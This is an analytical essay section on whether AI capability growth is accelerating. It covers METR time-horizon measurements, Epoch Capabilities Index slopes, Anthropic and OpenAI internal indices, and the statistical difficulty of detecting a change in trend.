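In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Growth was still exponential on coding and other tasks whose results a computer can check. This is good evidence against time horizons levelling off at a few hours, but a ceiling far above a working week remains as plausible as before.

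### Changes of slope that became clear later

A change in a trend can take a long time to recognize. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from April 2024 would have been about 12 points too low by December 2025.

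Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, an error of 12 points is a fivefold error in task length. Whether people call progress linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Steady progress of 14 points a year is linear on the index but exponential in the time horizon, which doubles about every four months.

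Nobody could have seen the change in the scores in April 2024. Suppose the best models typically score two points above or below their trend. The gap between the old and new trends grows by seven points a year, so it takes about seven months to reach four points, and even then a single unusually good model could explain it. An analyst who looks for a break later has many possible dates to choose from, and choosing the best one always improves the fit somewhat, even if the true slope never changed. The evidence for a break therefore has to be stronger than an ordinary significance test would require.

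More recent data leave the same uncertainty. In November 2026, METR published a study of internal records at the AI developer Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

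Whether the data show a new slope depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi says one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. A jump and a steeper slope give similar scores at first but very different forecasts, much as an S-shaped curve and an exponential do.

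The change is also far less visible across the industry. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives rates of 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's index and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. Naam suggests much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. If so, one developer's curve could steepen a lot while the curve for the best available model hardly changed.

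### Different tasks and success rates

An exponential trend on METR's original tasks may not hold for other work. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has published success rates for its own research tasks. The Russian report gives them for two ranges of task length, and the later figures are from autumn 2026.

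| Time a human would need | March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's logistic curve to each pair of figures, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% time horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a factor of 2.6. The 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became flatter. This is a crude calculation from two points, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents. But the result agrees with Naam, who puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes after some adjustments and finds that it grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

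On METR's own suite, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so either could represent the trend. In OpenAI's figures, whether growth looks fast or slow depends on which horizon is used. A forecast of exponential growth therefore has to specify the tasks, the success rate, and the years used in the fit.
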